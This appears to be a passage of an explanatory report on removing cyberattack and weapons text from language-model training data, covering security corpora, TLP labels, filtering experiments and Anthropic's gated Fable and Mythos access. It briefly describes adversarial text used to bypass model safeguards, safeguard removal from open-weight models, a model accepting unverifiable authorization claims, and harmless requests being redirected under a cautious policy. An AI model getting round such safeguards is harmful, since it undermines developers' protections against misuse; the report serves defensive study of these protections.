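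Cisco built its own crawler instead. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) explains that FineWeb's quality filters would discard useful security text, such as vulnerability descriptions full of code and abbreviations. Cisco's crawler started from security websites and followed links only from relevant pages. It gathered more than 4 TiB of raw data, which the team reduced to 5.1 billion tokens by filtering for topic and language and removing duplicates and personal information.

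The team also repeated high-quality text about attackers' methods so that the model would train on it more often. A filter meant to limit help to attackers would remove some of that text.

Newer projects use more openly offensive material. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) combines 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text with a smaller curated set. A quarter of the curated tokens come from 4,032 documents on offensive skills, including hacking tutorials, examples of malicious input and accounts of authorized break-ins. These documents average almost 9,500 tokens, long enough to explain a technique in full. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that the model's offensive knowledge could be misused.

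*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) trains a small Spanish-language model on data that includes 2,385 translated entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. *HackerSignal* (2026) links hacker-forum posts, exploit code and official advisories that concern the same vulnerability. The corpus is for research on threat analysis, but the links would also save an attacker some search time. Other recent projects use more conventional sources. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) used public reports, advisories and books, and *MiST* (2026) started from vulnerability records, selected threat reports and reference catalogs.

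### Licenses and lost labels

Trend Micro released Primus under ODC-BY, a license that lets anyone reuse a database if they credit it. The license covers the database as a whole and doesn't settle the copyright in each report inside it. Suryanto and colleagues say that some of their curated material may be copyrighted and that they won't redistribute it without permission. They also say that Cisco has not released its dataset, so outsiders can't search it for marked documents as they can with Primus.

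Suryanto and colleagues also describe their data as non-sensitive and taken only from publicly available sources. Using only public sources would not exclude a TLP:AMBER alert that had been leaked to an open forum.

An open dataset can also spread a leaked document further. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (October 2026) still uses Primus, with an extra filter for educational quality. As with Common Crawl's archives, deleting a leaked alert later wouldn't remove the copies developers already have.

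Ordinary cleaning can separate a text from its label. A common rule, from a dataset called C4, deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation. It would remove the line "TLP:AMBER" and keep the report below it. Yu and colleagues left that rule out, but they had language models rewrite some badly formatted pages as blog posts, textbook passages or questions and answers. The rewritten pages might not include the label. Kassianik and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs, which could include a header that appears in thousands of documents. A developer who wants to check labels therefore has to do it before these steps.

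### What leading developers say they remove

OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for its open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quoted this statement from the model's documentation.

Anthropic discloses less about what it removes. Its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September says the company cleaned its data with methods "including deduplication and classification," but doesn't specify what the classifiers looked for. The company also says its crawler doesn't open pages that require a login.

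No leading developer appears to have announced that it removed cyberattack text before training. The closest statement is about Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. ITPro quoted the company as saying that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic could have done that by removing text or by changing a later stage of training.

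Some may do so without announcing it. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that the large companies avoid giving details because of competition and copyright risk. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

### Experiments on biological and weapons text

In August 2025, researchers published two experiments that tested whether removing dangerous text from training data would reduce a model's knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biological threats. According to EleutherAI's summary of the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. It approved about 90% of the documents and sent any with two or more blocked terms to a classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The search took very little computing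 power and left only about a tenth of the corpus for the classifier, which needed more.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance at completing statements about biological threats when they weren't shown a list of possible answers, but filtering barely reduced their general knowledge.

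The researchers also compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The two worked about equally well overall, but filtering did better on average when an attacker added specially chosen text to the question to bypass the safeguards. This is a good reason to filter the training data of a model that anyone can download, because its users can remove safeguards that the developer added later.

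Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. They reported that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities.

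A summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the accuracy as 33.7% before filtering and about 30.8% after. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the model trained on unfiltered data knew little about the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a much stronger model.

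Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would have needed about 7,000 times as much training compute as an unfiltered model to do equally well on medicine. The effect was weaker in smaller models.

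Removing only part of a document could suit threat reports. In principle, a developer could cut the passage on how TRISIS replaced the controller's logic and keep the advice about the controller's key switch. This would probably be harder than filtering out medical text, which has a distinctive vocabulary, because the two parts of a threat report use much the same words.

### Why the results may not carry over to cyberattacks

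A model can learn much of what it needs for a cyberattack from ordinary programming material. Someone who understands how a web server handles memory, and can write and debug code, has many of the skills needed to exploit a flaw in the server. A developer can't remove that material from the training data without ruining the model's ability to program. An AI agent can also make up for some missing knowledge by running its code, reading the error message and trying again, which it can't do with a pathogen.

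Security terms are also harder to blocklist. Kassianik and colleagues first selected pages with a list of about 800 terms and found that this let through too many irrelevant pages. They were only trying to identify pages about security, which is easier than identifying pages that would help an attacker. Words such as "payload" and "injection" appear in tutorials for web developers, and "injection" also appears in advice about vaccines. A classifier could categorize most of these pages correctly, but it would have to check far more of the corpus.

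Filtering would also harm defenders more. The tests that Trend Micro and Cisco used include tracing a vulnerability to its root cause, a routine task for defenders. A model trained on no text about exploitation would probably do this badly.

Finally, attackers often want to exploit something that became public after the model's training data ends. The training data for Anthropic's September models ends in June 2026, so it couldn't have included information about the PHP vulnerability that researchers found in August, even without filtering. An attacker would have to give the model a description of the vulnerability, much as Trend Micro's researchers gave their model the Earth Alux report.

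Filtering cyber text could still work, since a filtered model might be less help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or which documents to supply. Researchers could test this by training matching models with and without attack text and having both attempt real intrusion tasks on a test network, because multiple-choice questions would miss much of what matters.

### A filter that uses TLP labels

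A developer could try a simpler rule that drops documents marked RED, AMBER or GREEN and keeps those that are marked CLEAR or have no label. Like the Deep Ignorance filter, it could have two stages. A text search would find pages containing a restrictive label, and a classifier would then separate marked documents from pages that only mention the label.

The invented corpus from the counting exercise had 40,000 pages with such a label. About 2,400 were marked documents, and 320 of those explained an attack method in detail. Suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of the marked documents and mistakes 2% of the other pages for marked ones. The developer would then remove:

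- 2,160 marked documents, including 288 that explain an attack in detail
- 752 other pages, such as TLP guides, software manuals and training exercises

About a quarter of the removed pages would therefore be harmless, though losing 752 pages from a corpus of billions would hardly matter. The material that the filter misses matters more. The RedSage team collected 4,032 documents on offensive skills, 14 times the 288 detailed accounts that this filter would catch in the whole corpus. Not all of those documents are dangerous, but they are only one team's selection from public sources.

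The table shows how the rule would treat some typical documents.

| Document | Filter's decision | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked AMBER list of a gang's servers | Drops it | None |
| Leaked GREEN account of the invented hospital's backup trick | Drops it | High |
| The same account, copied to a forum without its label | Keeps it | High |
| Dragos' TRISIS report, marked WHITE | Keeps it | Some |
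| Public hacking tutorial with no label | Keeps it | Some to high |
| AMBER advisory that its source later published without changing the label | Drops it | Usually low |

Dropping the published advisory would be a mistake, because its source wanted the public to read it. The developer could avoid some of these mistakes by keeping marked documents found on their source's own website, but would then have to identify each document's source.

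The strongest argument for this filter is that it respects the source. A bank that shares an alert with other banks hasn't agreed to let a chatbot repeat it to strangers, and a developer who finds the label knows that. Removing the alert protects the bank's name and any live server addresses, even if the text contains nothing dangerous. It might also make ISAC members more willing to share, because a leak would do less lasting damage.

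The filter would also cost little to run, because it would need only a text search and a small classifier, and nobody would have to decide which techniques are dangerous. Outsiders could test the rule by posting harmless marked pages and checking whether an open dataset later included them, which would be harder to do with a secret hazard classifier. However, the developer should not publish the addresses of the pages it removed, because they would lead readers to leaked documents.

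The filter would be weak protection against attacks, because a label records the audience its source chose, not how dangerous the text is. A developer who relied on the filter might wrongly conclude that the dangerous text was gone.

The labels wouldn't be much use for training a better filter, either. A classifier trained on RED and AMBER documents would probably learn to recognize victims' names and server addresses, since sources often use those labels to protect those details. It might then rate a list of addresses as more dangerous than a tutorial on breaking into a hospital. A developer could use a separate classifier for hazards and keep the label filter for confidentiality.

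### Levels based on what data adds to a model

Biologists have proposed levels that do measure hazard. Crook and Pannu (2026) introduced Biosecurity Data Levels for data used to train AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out the proposal. The levels run from 0 to 4 and resemble laboratory biosafety levels. A dataset's level depends on how much it could contribute to worrying abilities in a model, and each level adds access restrictions to those of the level below.

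The authors expect most biological data to stay open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explained that the restrictions would cover only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse, and reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Crook and Pannu, however, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, and the levels are meant to help design those controls.

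Similar levels for cyber data would almost reverse the hospital's TLP labels. The hospital's name, which it marked RED, would go at the bottom because it teaches a model nothing about attacks. The detailed account of the backup trick would go higher, even if the hospital had published it. Levels for whole datasets could also account for the effect of collecting many pieces. One more tutorial adds little to a model already trained on thousands, but a collection of thousands sorted by technique may add a good deal.

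Enforcing such levels would be harder for cyber data. New data on dangerous viruses mostly comes from laboratories and goes into a limited number of databases, whose managers can check who is requesting access. Exploit code and attack write-ups come from thousands of companies and hobbyists, who post them wherever they like. A cyber version could cover collections that don't yet exist, such as a company's private archive of working exploits, but it could do little about text already on the web.

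Restrictions on data can also slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection with a scenario in which the levels were in force during the first days of the pandemic. Security teams face the same problem more often. On the day attackers start exploiting a new vulnerability, defenders need the details that would be assigned a high level.

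### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also leave the training data alone and control who uses the finished model, and for what. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends this for biology, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. Anthropic already does it for biology and cybersecurity.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. That June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that everyone could use Fable, but that requests on some sensitive topics would go to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the redirected requests were harmless. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos, the same model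 as Fable with some safeguards lifted.

Anthropic released the latest versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through two verification programs. Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, so Fable hasn't been trained to know less than Mythos.

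| | Traffic Light Protocol | Biosecurity Data Levels | Claude Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Sharing of information | Access to datasets | Use of a trained model |
| What the restriction depends on | The audience the source wants | How much the data could add to dangerous abilities | The subject of the request and whether Anthropic has vetted the user |
| When it applies | When a recipient passes something on | Before training | When someone sends a request |
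| What a leak would do | Readers could ignore the label | Anyone could train on the data | A thief could run the model without the outside safeguards |

Vetting users resembles an ISAC's membership check, but Anthropic can also limit the help each user gets. A bank that receives an AMBER alert can read all of it and forward it by mistake, whereas a Fable user can get help with ordinary programming but be refused help with a break-in. Anthropic can change which requests are refused without retraining the model. It now lets Fable users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps developers fix their own programs but could also help an attacker find a way to break in.

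Anthropic has to enforce these limits continuously because the model still has the knowledge. Its September system card reported no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but also that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It is therefore important to check users' identities before they get access, instead of relying on the model to judge their explanations.

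This approach works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't vet users or block their requests. It can still remove dangerous text before training, so the evidence on filtering matters most for open-weight models.
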